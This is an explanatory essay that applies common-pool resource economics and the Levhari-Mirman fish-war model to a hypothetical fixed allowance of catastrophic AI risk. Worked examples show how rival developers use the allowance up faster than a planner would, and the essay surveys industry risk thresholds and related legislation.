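# How rival AI developers use up a shared allowance of catastrophic risk

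## Why a shared risk allowance is a common pool

A shared risk allowance is a fixed total of catastrophic risk that all developers of advanced AI may jointly create, much as a carbon budget limits the total emissions of all countries. A developer draws on the allowance whenever it trains, runs or releases a system that could contribute to a catastrophe. The benefit goes mainly to that developer, as revenue or a lead over its competitors, but the allowance shrinks for everyone. Economists have studied the same arrangement in fisheries since the 1950s. Where nobody controls access, rivals tend to use a resource sooner and more heavily than a single owner would.

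No government or company appears to have adopted an allowance of this kind. It is a model that separates two questions people usually raise together: how much catastrophic risk society should accept from AI, and how competition affects the pace at which developers create that risk. The model takes the amount as given and is used to study the pace.

### A unit that adds up

Probabilities make a poor currency for an allowance because they do not add. If one developer's system carries a 50% chance of catastrophe and a rival's system carries another 50%, independently, the joint chance is 75%, not 100%. Cumulative hazard avoids the problem. Hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Adding it up over time and over developers gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe P follows from it:

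P = 1 − exp(−H), or equally H = −ln(1 − P)

In the example, each developer draws −ln(0.5) = 0.693. The draws sum to 1.386, which converts back to a total probability of 1 − exp(−1.386) = 75%. A 1% limit on the total probability of catastrophe equals a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005. Hazard and probability are nearly equal at levels this low, so the allowance can be treated as about 1%.

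A developer whose systems carry a hazard of 0.001 per year would use up a risk allowance of 0.01005 in ten years, and five such developers would use it up in two. Adding their hazards gives the exact total only if one developer's activity doesn't change the danger from another's. If competition leads both to cut their testing short, the total is higher than the sum of separate estimates.

Safety regulators in other industries usually limit a rate instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. These limits do not cap the total risk, whereas an allowance does, and it never refills.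 Ten million flight-hours at the aviation limit add up to a hazard of 0.01, which would use nearly all of a 1% allowance, and the next ten million add the same amount.

### Existing limits on AI risk

A shared allowance requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and in 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had not done so. The companies had begun to publish *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities beyond which a system needs stronger protection. They had no clear *risk thresholds*, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues argued that setting a risk limit in advance ties a company's conduct to what society will accept and makes it harder for the company to rationalize whatever risk it later finds. They also noted that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate and that a numerical limit rewards low estimates.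 They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should explore risk thresholds too, as the most legitimate source of a limit. Both objections are stronger for a shared allowance, because the risk estimates of rival companies would have to be added together and each company has a reason to understate its own.

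At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most of the frameworks that followed defined their thresholds by model capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), all six of the forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published a framework by June 2025, though their risk estimates remained largely qualitative. The same document uses the term "risk creep" for cases in which many models each add a little risk and the additions compound, even though no model crosses its own threshold.

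A year later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds still did not match. Companies had set them ad hoc and disagreed even about which categories of risk to cover. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, but gives no number for biological risk because they judged the evidence too thin. Even a common minimum would not cap the total risk across companies. Ten companies that each stay just under the same limit can together create up to ten times the risk it allows one company.

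Two state laws and a draft federal bill apply their tests to a single company or model, with no running total across the industry. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, require companies to mitigate risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would block models that threaten harm on the same scale. The White House and leading AI companies have also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but it is voluntary, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business,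 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in regulation.

Anthropic has acknowledged that developers contribute to a shared total of risk, writing that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was a collective action problem. The new policy therefore separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. The recommendations match capabilities with protections but do not set an amount of risk for developers to divide.

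Dividing a "risk budget" within a single system is a familiar practice. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for continually estimating an AI system's risk, divides one among datasets, hardware and models, and warns that unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another. A designer who controls all the components can correct that, but rival companies have no common designer to do so.

### Common pools and open access

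In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom defined a common-pool resource as a system large enough to make it difficult, though not impossible, to exclude people from its benefits. She distinguished the stock from the units that users take from it. Many boats can share a fishing ground, but a fish caught by one is no longer available to the others. The risk allowance has the same structure. If one developer draws 0.002 from an allowance of 0.01005, the others have 0.00805 left.

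It is also hard to exclude developers from the allowance. Without a licensing system, nobody has the authority to forbid a developer to draw on it. The British committee lists both a power to stop and controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, weakens control further, since anyone can then copy the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards.

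*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) describes two ways to use a common pool: people can harvest from a resource, as they do with fish, or use it as a sink for unwanted by-products, as they do with the atmosphere. Developers use a shared risk allowance in the second way, by adding risk. Margaret McKean, another scholar of common property, classes an environmental sink at a given instant as a public good, which everyone enjoys alike, but a sink over time as a common-pool good. Likewise, today's level of catastrophic danger is the same for everybody, but each developer's use leaves less of the allowance for the others to use later. Fish breed, so a fleet that takes no more than the yearly regrowth can continue indefinitely. The allowance does not regrow, so continued use at any rate will eventually exhaust it.

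None of this settles what rules apply. *Common pool* describes the resource, and a society can govern the same resource in several ways:

- Under *open access*, no rule limits who may use it or how much.
- Under *common property*, a defined group shares it, sets rules for its members and keeps outsiders away.
- Under *private property*, an owner holds the whole or a share and can exclude others from it.
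- Under *government property*, the state decides who may use it.

The best-known essay on the subject, Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), caused much confusion by using the word "commons" for an imagined pasture that was open access. Each herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman adds animals and the pasture fails. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, replied that real village commons had members and rules. Where overgrazing threatened, English villages gave each user a quota, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese.

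Changing who legally owns a resource is also not enough to end open access. Dietz and colleagues describe how many governments, especially in developing countries, took over forests and inshore fisheries that they lacked the means to monitor. Often these resources became open access again, and users raced to take what was left. A law that set an AI risk allowance without any way to measure how much of it developers were using would risk the same outcome.

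Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, also argues against Hardin that the problem comes from the lack of exclusive rights, not from scarcity itself. The same is true of the risk allowance, since a sole developer would face the same limit of 0.01005 but have no rival who could use it up first. Karpoff quotes two US government biologists who saw this problem in Alaska's fish canneries in 1919. They wrote that whatever a canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

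### What open access wastes

The standard account of the loss is Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). It argued that the problems people called overexploitation arose because the sea yields no *economic rent*, the surplus of a resource's value over the cost of using it. To see why, suppose a boat costs 2 a day to run, and each boat's daily catch is worth 12 minus the number of boats on the fishing ground.

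| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A single owner would stop at five boats. An outsider would still profit from adding a sixth, which would catch fish worth 6 and cost 2. But the total catch would rise by only 1, because the existing boats would catch 5 less. Under open access, newcomers ignore that loss and keep arriving until the average catch equals the cost of a boat. This happens at ten boats, when the total catch is worth 20 and the boats cost 20.

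Free entry is an extreme case, and frontier AI has a limited number of serious competitors. Analysing a fixed number of users requires the concept of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Ostrom gives the example of two herders. Each earns 10 if both show restraint and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Either herder can therefore gain 1 by abandoning joint restraint, so it is not an equilibrium. Joint overgrazing is an equilibrium because a herder who holds back alone falls from 0 to −1.

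In the fishery, if n identical owners each choose a fleet size (fractions of a boat allowed), their combined net gain at equilibrium is 100n/(n + 1)². One owner earns 25, two together earn 22.2, five earn 13.9 and ten earn 8.3. Two rivals are enough to waste part of the value, as Karpoff also notes, but the loss becomes complete, as in Gordon's result, only as the number of users grows without limit. The loss is also less than complete when users differ, because those with low costs keep some surplus.

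### Adding time

The fishery table leaves out time, which is the main consideration for the allowance. One developer's draw this year does not necessarily make a rival's draw this year less useful, but it brings forward the date the allowance runs out. Analysing that effect requires four more ideas.

*Discounting* means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. With a yearly discount factor β of 0.95, or a discount rate ρ of about 5%, a benefit of 100 is worth 95 today if it comes in a year and about 60 if it comes in ten. Rivalry can make people discount more heavily. According to *Governing the Commons*, users who believe that others can destroy a resource no matter what they themselves do begin to discount its future heavily, even after years of restraint.

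*Diminishing returns*, by contrast, favor smaller draws over several years. Suppose a developer's benefit grows with the square root of its yearly draw, and a draw of 0.001 brings a benefit of 10. Drawing 0.004 in a single year then brings 20, while drawing 0.001 in each of four years brings 37.1, even with a yearly discount factor of 0.95. A developer that owned its share outright would therefore spread its draws over time.

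Whether a developer that draws less from a common pool now can use the saving later depends on how its rivals respond to what it leaves. An *open-loop strategy* is a schedule of draws that a player fixes at the start and never revises, such as 0.002 this year, 0.0015 next year, and so on. If its rival follows such a schedule, a developer that draws 0.001 less this year can draw that full 0.001 later. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each player's strategy depends only on the current state, here the remaining allowance, and no player can gain by deviating at any state. Suppose that two developers each draw a quarter of whatever is left every year. If one leaves an extra 0.001 in the pool, its rival takes a quarter of that saving the next year and eventually half of it. Restraint therefore partly benefits the competitor, and the fish-war model of Levhari and Mirman (1980) can be used to calculate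 how much faster the pool empties as a result.

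## The fish-war model and its version for a fixed allowance

In *The Great Fish War*, written when countries often disputed fishing rights, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modeled two countries that fish the same stock. Each country knows that both catches affect how many fish there will be next year. Levhari and Mirman solved for a Markov perfect equilibrium. In *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, Amir and Nannerup (2000) called the model the leading one of its kind in discrete time, where time advances in steps such as years. Part of the model's appeal is that it can be solved exactly with a little calculus.

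### Stock, catch and benefit

Let S be the stock of fish at the start of a year and C the total catch. Next year's stock is

S(next year) = (S − C)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and describes regrowth. The stock S is measured in units of the size at which an unfished stock levels off, so a full sea has S = 1. If α is 0.5 and the fleets leave 0.36, the stock grows to 0.6 by the next year. If nobody fishes that year, it reaches 0.77 the year after.

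A country that catches c gets a benefit of ln c, the natural logarithm of its own catch. Returns diminish strongly, since doubling the catch always adds the same benefit, 0.69, whether the country goes from 1 ton to 2 or from 10 tons to 20. Benefit also falls without limit as the catch approaches zero, so no country ever chooses to use up the stock. Each country maximizes the sum of its yearly benefits, with a benefit t years away multiplied by β^t.

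A rival's catch reduces a country's benefit only in later years, by leaving fewer fish. Levhari and Mirman called this link a "dynamic externality". Countries that sold their fish in the same market would also push down each other's prices, but the model leaves that out.

### What a planner would take

The benchmark is a planner who maximizes the countries' joint discounted benefit. Since returns diminish, the planner divides any total catch C equally among the n countries, and each gets a benefit of ln(C/n) = ln C − ln n. Because ln n is constant, the planner chooses the same total catch as a single owner would.

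Write V(S) for the highest discounted benefit that a stock of S can provide. It must satisfy

V(S) = the maximum over C of [ln C + βV((S − C)^α)]

We guess a solution of the form V(S) = k ln S plus a constant, with k still unknown. The planner leaves R = S − C in the sea, so next year's stock is R^α. The future is therefore worth βk × α ln R = bk ln R, plus a constant, where b = αβ.

1. One more unit of catch adds 1/C to today's benefit and takes bk/R from the future. At the best catch these are equal, which gives R = bkC.
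2. If C and R are fixed shares of S, then ln C and ln R both rise one for one with ln S. The right-hand side of the equation for V therefore contains (1 + bk) ln S and the left-hand side contains k ln S. Hence k = 1 + bk, or k = 1/(1 − b).
3. Substituting k into step 1 gives R = bC/(1 − b). Since S = C + R, it follows that C = (1 − b)S.

The planner takes the share 1 − b every year and leaves b. A more patient planner takes a smaller share. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, b is 0.475, so the planner takes 52.5%.

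### What rivals take

Now suppose n countries each choose their own catch. If each of one country's rivals takes a share w of the stock S, and that country catches c, the remaining stock is R = S − (n − 1)wS − c.

Steps 1 and 2 are the same as before, with c in place of C, so the country's best choice satisfies R = bc/(1 − b). All the extra fishing occurs because each rival weighs the remaining fish against only its own catch, while the planner weighs them against everybody's catch.

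In equilibrium every country takes the same share, so c = wS and R = (1 − nw)S. Substituting both gives 1 − nw = bw/(1 − b), and therefore

w = (1 − b)/(n − (n − 1)b)

Together the rivals leave the share b/(n − (n − 1)b). Amir and Nannerup derive this formula for two players, and Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, and *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) give it for any number. If its rivals all take a fixed share, a country can't do better with a more elaborate rule, even one that reacts to past catches, because it faces an ordinary one-person problem that the formula already solves.

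With b = 0.475, two rivals each take 34.4% of the stock a year and leave 31.1%. Their stock eventually settles at 0.311 and yields a total catch of 0.214 a year. The planner's stock settles at 0.475 and yields 0.249, so the rivals end up with fewer fish even though they take a larger share of their stock.

For some resources, the difference determines whether the stock survives. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage each year. If β is 0.95 and the growth rate is 8%, the stock rises forever under a planner but shrinks toward zero under two rivals.

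The general pattern holds beyond these exact formulas. Antoniadou and colleagues prove that adding a player raises the total rate of use in any game of this type whose only equilibrium has every player taking the same fixed share. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) again compares a planner with a Markov perfect equilibrium, and reports a "tragedy of the commons" for a stock spread over several connected sites.

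### A stock that never regrows

A risk allowance has no regrowth, which corresponds to α = 1. Next year's stock is then simply this year's stock minus the total catch. Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, identify this as the case of a depletable resource. For AI, S becomes the remaining allowance, a catch becomes a draw and the countries become developers. Since b now equals β, the results are:

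| | Planner | n rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Share each developer draws in a year | (1 − β)/n | (1 − β)/(n − (n − 1)β) |
| Share left for the next year | β | β/(n − (n − 1)β) |

Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, analyze the same fixed-stock game with a family of benefit curves that has the logarithm as a limiting case. They too find that the total rate of use rises with the number of players and with their impatience. Economists have also applied such models to intangible stocks. Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, describes work that treats the effectiveness of antibiotics and pesticides as an exhaustible common resource. Each dose a farmer applies helps resistance spread, which uses up a little of that effectiveness, and the farmer ignores most of the harm to others.

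No published paper appears to have solved the fish-war model for an AI risk allowance. The running example and the loss calculations below are new and follow from the formulas above.

Rival fleets end up with a permanently smaller yearly catch, but rival developers eventually use the whole allowance, just as the planner does. As long as the cap holds, the eventual probability of catastrophe is therefore the same in both cases. Rivalry changes how early the developers create the risk and how much benefit they get from it.

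### From yearly steps to continuous use

Developers do not make one decision a year, so it helps to shorten the step. Over a short time Δ the discount factor is about 1 − ρΔ. The planner's formula then gives a total draw of about ρΔ × S. The rivals' formula gives each of them ρΔ/(1 + (n − 1)ρΔ) of S, which is also about ρΔ × S when Δ is small. In the limit, the planner uses the allowance at the rate ρS and n rivals use it at the rate nρS. If S₀ is the initial allowance, the amounts left after t years are

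planner: S₀ exp(−ρt)

rivals: S₀ exp(−nρt)

Each rival uses as much of the remaining allowance as the planner would let all developers use together, so three rivals with a discount rate of 5% use up the allowance at the same rate as a single planner with a discount rate of 15%.

Amir and Nannerup note that the original fishery model has no Markov perfect equilibrium in continuous time. The fixed-stock version can have one. Mitra and Sorger cite a condition from earlier work by Clemhout and Wan, which requires returns to diminish fast enough for the number of players. Logarithmic benefit satisfies this condition for any number of players.

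Drawing a fixed percentage is only one possible equilibrium. Long reports that shared exhaustible resources generally have a continuum of others, in which draws are not proportional to the stock. According to *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025), Dockner and Long argued in 1993 that these nonproportional rules reduce the waste, but Wirl showed in 2007 that they do so only with a special kind of benefit curve.

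One reason to focus on the proportional rule is the way Levhari and Mirman found it. They started with a game that lasts a single year, in which the players simply divide the whole stock, and then added earlier years one at a time. Antoniadou and colleagues show that this procedure converges to the proportional equilibrium. For three developers with a 5% discount rate and a fixed allowance, the share that each draws is:

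| Years remaining, including this one | Share drawn by each developer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 25.3% |
| 10 | 9.9% |
| No end date | 4.4% |

The first rows describe an allowance that expires on a known date. Any allowance left on that date becomes worthless, so the draws are much larger.

### Three developers and a 1% allowance

Three identical developers share the 1% allowance, a cumulative hazard of 0.01005, and each discounts the future at 5% a year. The planner would let them draw a total of 5% of the remaining allowance per year, or 1.67% each. As rivals, they each draw 5% of it per year, for a total of 15%.

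The last two columns of this table give one developer's draw at that moment, as a yearly rate in millionths of a unit of hazard.

| Year | Allowance used, planner's path | Allowance used, rivals | One developer's draw, planner's path | One developer's draw, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 168 | 503 |
| 5 | 22% | 53% | 130 | 237 |
| 10 | 39% | 78% | 102 | 112 |
| 20 | 63% | 95% | 62 | 25 |
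| 40 | 86% | 99.8% | 23 | 1 |

After ten years, developers have created a cumulative catastrophe probability of about 0.4% on the planner's path and about 0.8% under rivalry. Half of the allowance is gone after 13.9 years (ln 2 / 0.05) on the planner's path and after 4.6 years (ln 2 / 0.15) under rivalry.

The rivals' draws start three times as high as on the planner's path but fall three times as fast. From year 11 onward each rival draws less than it would on the planner's path, and by year 20 it draws about 40% as much.

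If developers made decisions once a year, these figures would change only slightly. Each rival would take 4.4% of the remaining allowance each year, and together they would use 76% of the allowance in ten years instead of 78%. The figures differ because developers could not respond to each other's draws until the next year.

### Why saving does not pay

Sinn (1984) traces the common-pool problem to each owner's fear that others will extract and sell part of what it leaves underground.

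In the running example, suppose one developer leaves an extra 100 units in the pool to use in ten years. Its two rivals each draw 5% of the pool a year, so the saving shrinks by 10% a year and only 37 units remain after ten years. The developer also discounts the future at 5% a year, so it behaves as though its discount rate were 15%.

With yearly steps, the condition that Mitra and Sorger use makes the same point. In the logarithmic case, a developer's draws follow the rule

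next year's draw = β × (1 − (n − 1)w) × this year's draw

The term in brackets is the fraction of an additional unit that remains after the rivals' draws. In the example it is 0.911, so each developer's draw falls by 13.3% a year. The planner's version of the rule has no such term, and draws fall by only 4.9% a year.

Each rival draws 5% of the remaining allowance whether it has two competitors or nine, because competitors affect its choice in two opposite ways that cancel exactly when benefit is logarithmic. They take part of what it saves, which is a reason to draw more now. They also leave it with less in later years, which makes an additional unit more valuable then and is a reason to save. Each developer therefore draws at the rate it would choose as sole owner, and the total rate is the sum of these rates.

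### What rivalry costs each developer

The loss is the difference between two sums of discounted benefit. Suppose that a developer's draws start at c₀ and fall at a constant rate g. Its benefit at time t is ln c₀ − gt, and the discounted total over all future time is

(ln c₀)/ρ − g/ρ²

On the planner's path a developer's draws start at ρS₀/n and fall at the rate ρ. Under rivalry they start at ρS₀ and fall at the rate nρ. The totals are therefore

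planner's path: [ln(ρS₀) − ln n − 1]/ρ

rivalry: [ln(ρS₀) − n]/ρ

The higher initial draws under rivalry add (ln n)/ρ to each developer's payoff, but the faster decline subtracts (n − 1)/ρ, which is always larger when there are at least two developers. Rivalry therefore lowers each developer's payoff by the difference, (n − 1 − ln n)/ρ.

A difference between logarithms is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into a permanent cut. Suppose that a developer stays on the planner's path but each of its draws yields only as much as a draw f times as large. Its discounted total then changes by (ln f)/ρ, which is negative because f is below 1. Setting this change equal to the loss from rivalry gives

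f = n × exp(−(n − 1))

| Developers | Value of rivalry, as a fraction of the planner's path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

For each of three rivals, competition is as bad as losing 59% of the yield of every draw forever, which leaves 41%. The discount rate doesn't affect this loss. A lower rate slows both paths in the same proportion, but it also makes developers care more about the distant years in which rivalry hurts them, and the two effects cancel. With yearly decisions, the fractions left are slightly higher, at 75% for two developers and 44% for three. The two-player value functions that Amir and Nannerup derive also give 75%.

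The figures for five and ten developers deserve little weight as forecasts. They are so low because logarithmic benefit heavily penalizes the tiny draws that remain after rivals have nearly emptied the pool. Even with three developers, the rivals' total discounted benefit stays above that of the planner's path for about 28 years, so managers who looked no further ahead would see no loss from the race.

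The same formulas show what happens if one developer holds back alone. In the next table, that developer draws either 1.67% of the remaining allowance a year, as the planner would want, or 5%. Its two competitors draw at the same rate as each other. Each entry compares the developer's benefit with its benefit on the planner's path, measured as before.

| | Competitors draw 1.67% each | Competitors draw 5% each |
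|---|---|---|
| It draws 1.67% | 100% | 26% |
| It draws 5% | 154% | 41% |

In both columns, the developer does better by drawing 5%, although all three developers would prefer the top-left outcome to the bottom-right one. Ostrom's two herders face the same dilemma. Restraint by one developer also helps its competitors. If two developers draw 5% and the third cuts its draw to 1.67%, the value of the game to each of the two nearly doubles, from 41% to 79%.

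### What the model assumes

These results rest on five assumptions, each of which simplifies the situation of real AI developers.

- Benefit from draws diminishes, and does so logarithmically. Other curves would change how much each rival draws. The logarithm also makes technical progress neutral. If better safety methods let developers get 10% more from the same draw each year, neither path would change, because the improvement adds the same amount to benefit whatever a developer draws.
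- All developers are identical. They have the same discount rate and benefit equally from a draw of a given size, so a well-funded leader and a small follower behave alike.
- Everyone can observe the remaining allowance. It need not be predictable, however. Antoniadou and colleagues show that random shocks which raise or lower the stock by some percentage do not affect the players' shares when benefit is logarithmic. Developers would thus respond to a revised estimate of the remaining allowance by drawing the same percentage of the new figure. The same authors call this a "knife-edge" case, since uncertainty does change behavior under the other benefit curves they study.
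- There is no prize for being first. A developer's benefit depends only on its own draws, so it cannot win customers or a lasting lead by drawing before its competitors. The race in the running example comes entirely from the shared pool.
- Catastrophe causes the developers no direct loss. They care about hazard only because it uses up the allowance. With a 1% allowance, the chance that a catastrophe cuts off their future benefits is small, but a developer that feared the catastrophe itself would have a separate reason for restraint.

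## What makes depletion faster or slower

In the running example, three rivals use up the allowance three times as fast as the planner would. That factor depends on logarithmic benefit, equal patience and a fixed number of developers. Changing these assumptions can slow the rivals to near the planner's pace, or it can remove the steady equilibrium, so that they rush to use up the allowance.

### How fast returns diminish

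The logarithm belongs to a family of benefit curves with *constant relative curvature*, written η. When a developer doubles its draw, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^η. That is a fall of half at η = 1 (the logarithmic case), three quarters at η = 2, and about 29% at η = 0.5 (the square-root curve). The higher a developer's η, the more strongly it prefers steady draws to taking a lot now and little later.

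A sole owner plans its draws so that the value of one more unit rises at the discount rate ρ, because otherwise it could gain by moving a unit from one year to another. Each 1% fall in the draw raises that value by η%, so draws must fall at the rate ρ/η. If the owner always draws the same fraction of the pool, the pool also shrinks at that rate, so the owner draws ρS/η a year from a pool of size S.

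Now let each of n rivals draw a fraction a of the pool. Whatever one of them saves leaks away at the rate (n − 1)a, so it acts as though its discount rate were ρ + (n − 1)a. Its draws fall at that rate divided by η, while the pool shrinks at the rate na. Setting the two equal gives

a = ρ/(1 − n + nη), for a total draw of nρS/(1 − n + nη)

Three rival developers deplete the pool 1.5 times as fast as the planner at η = 2, three times as fast at η = 1 and six times as fast at η = 0.8. These multiples arise because the developers react to one another. Suppose the pool starts to shrink one percentage point faster. Each developer's rivals account for two thirds of that point, so each developer's effective discount rate rises by two thirds of a point and its own draws speed up by 2/(3η) of a point. This makes the pool shrink faster still, which sets off another round of reactions, and the rounds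 add up. At η = 2 each round is a third the size of the one before, and the sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … is 1.5. At η = 0.8 each round is five sixths the size of the one before, and the sum is 6.

This table gives the number of years until half the allowance is gone, at a discount rate of 5%. The row for one developer also describes the planner's path.

| Developers | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
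| 1 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 2.8 | no steady equilibrium |

When returns diminish steeply (η = 2), even an unlimited number of rivals would take 13.9 years to use half the allowance. Diminishing returns this steep therefore provide much of the restraint that a regulator would otherwise have to impose.

### When everyone rushes

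With n developers, the feedback stops converging when η is (n − 1)/n or less, because each round of reactions is then at least as large as the last. This threshold is 1/2 for two developers, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five. At or below the threshold, no fixed percentage is high enough to be an equilibrium, because every developer would want to draw faster than the others.

The outcome then depends on how fast developers can physically draw on the allowance. *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1996) studies users whose curvature is at or below this limit and who each have a maximum rate at which they can harvest a renewable stock. Harvesting at full capacity until nothing remains is an equilibrium if there are enough users, or if they are impatient enough or have a large enough capacity. It is also an equilibrium whenever the discount rate is at least as high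 as the growth rate of a very small stock. A risk allowance does not grow, so it meets that condition at any positive discount rate.

When three developers with square-root benefit all draw at full speed, none of them gains by holding back. If one leaves a single unit in the pool, the race lasts a moment longer and each developer takes a third of that unit. The saver's third is part of a full-sized draw, so it earns the average benefit per unit, while the saver gave up the benefit of its last unit. On the square-root curve the average is twice the benefit of the last unit, so the saver recovers only two thirds of what it gave up, even before discounting. At η = 2/3 the average is three times the benefit of the last unit, and the saver breaks even. At higher η, a developer gains by holding back near the end, so drawing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

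If each of the three developers could draw at most 0.003 a year, they would empty the 0.01005 allowance in about 13 months. The planner would take almost seven years to use half of it. Sorger also proved that slower equilibria can exist alongside the rush, including some that keep the stock near its efficient level for any length of time, but the proof requires a stock that regrows quickly.

Depletion is somewhat slower when developers make decisions less often. Mitra and Sorger show that when users of a fixed stock act in discrete steps, an equilibrium with constant shares exists at every curvature below 1. By their formula, three developers with square-root benefit and a yearly discount factor of 0.95 use 81% of the allowance in the first year if they decide once a year, but 76% in the first month if they decide once a month. In the logarithmic case, the length of the step barely matters.

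The fixed-percentage rule is a special case. Gaudet and Lohoues (2005), in *On Limits to the Use of Linear Markov Strategies*, show that such equilibria exist only for certain pairings of benefit curve and growth function. Constant curvature and a stock that never grows are one such pairing, provided η is above the limit. An AI developer's real benefit curve may not be so smooth. A large training run is hard to do only partly, and if half a run is worth much less than half the value of a full one, returns increase over that range.

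### Patience

If benefit is logarithmic, a developer with discount rate ρᵢ uses the remaining allowance S at a rate of ρᵢS, whatever the others do. Three developers with discount rates of 5%, 5% and 40% therefore use it at a continuous rate of 50% a year, and half is gone in 1.4 years, compared with 4.6 years if all three had rates of 5%. The developer with the 40% rate eventually uses 80% of the allowance, and the other two use 10% each.

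A developer can act as if its discount rate were 40% without being unusually impatient. If it discounts at 5% but also expects a 30% chance each year of running out of money, it behaves almost exactly this way, because it gets nothing from any allowance left after it fails. One company with weak finances can therefore determine how fast the allowance is used up, even if the rest of the industry is patient.

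Mitra and Sorger find the same pattern for two users with equal curvature below 1. The less patient user takes more at every date, so being more patient slows total use but leaves a user with a smaller share of the resource.

Joosten reaches a similar conclusion in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem* (2011), which models a fishery with two users. Each user makes a permanent choice between a harmless technology and a damaging one that brings larger immediate catches. Very impatient users both choose the damaging technology and are content with the result. Somewhat more patient users also both choose it, but they face the same dilemma as Ostrom's two herders. When both are more patient still, one chooses the harmless technology and the other the damaging one. Very patient users both choose the harmless technology. Joosten then pairs users with different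 levels of patience. In five of the six pairings, the more patient user chooses the harmless technology and gets its second-worst outcome, while the other chooses the damaging one and gets its best. In the sixth, both choose the damaging technology.

The finding that enough patience on both sides ends the dilemma does not carry over to a fixed allowance, because it relies on the fish recovering. With logarithmic benefit, patience slows the rivals and the planner in the same proportion, so the rivals still use up the allowance three times as fast as the planner would. Below the curvature limit, patience hardly helps. In Mitra and Sorger's model, three users with square-root benefit take 75% of the stock in every period even when they do not discount the future.

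### Newcomers, and the expectation of newcomers

In the running example, a fourth developer raises the total draw from 15% to 20% of the remaining allowance a year, because the newcomer draws 5% and the three incumbents keep drawing 5% each. At η = 0.8, each incumbent doubles its draw from 12.5% to 25% when the fourth developer enters, and the total rises from 37.5% to 100% a year. Applied continuously, a rate of 100% a year leaves 37% of the allowance after one year. A fifth developer would start a rush at this η. At η = 2, the incumbents draw slightly less after an entry, which offsets part of the newcomer's draw.

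Developers may also react before anyone enters. Suppose three incumbents learn today that a fourth will arrive in two years. With logarithmic benefit, their reasons to draw early and to save still cancel, so they don't change their draws until the newcomer arrives. At η = 0.8, the fear of losing savings to the newcomer outweighs the reason to save. Each incumbent raises its draw at once from 12.5% to 22%, and 76% of the allowance is gone when the newcomer arrives, compared with 53% without the news. At η = 2, the reason to save is stronger, and each incumbent cuts its draw from 1.25% to about 1%.

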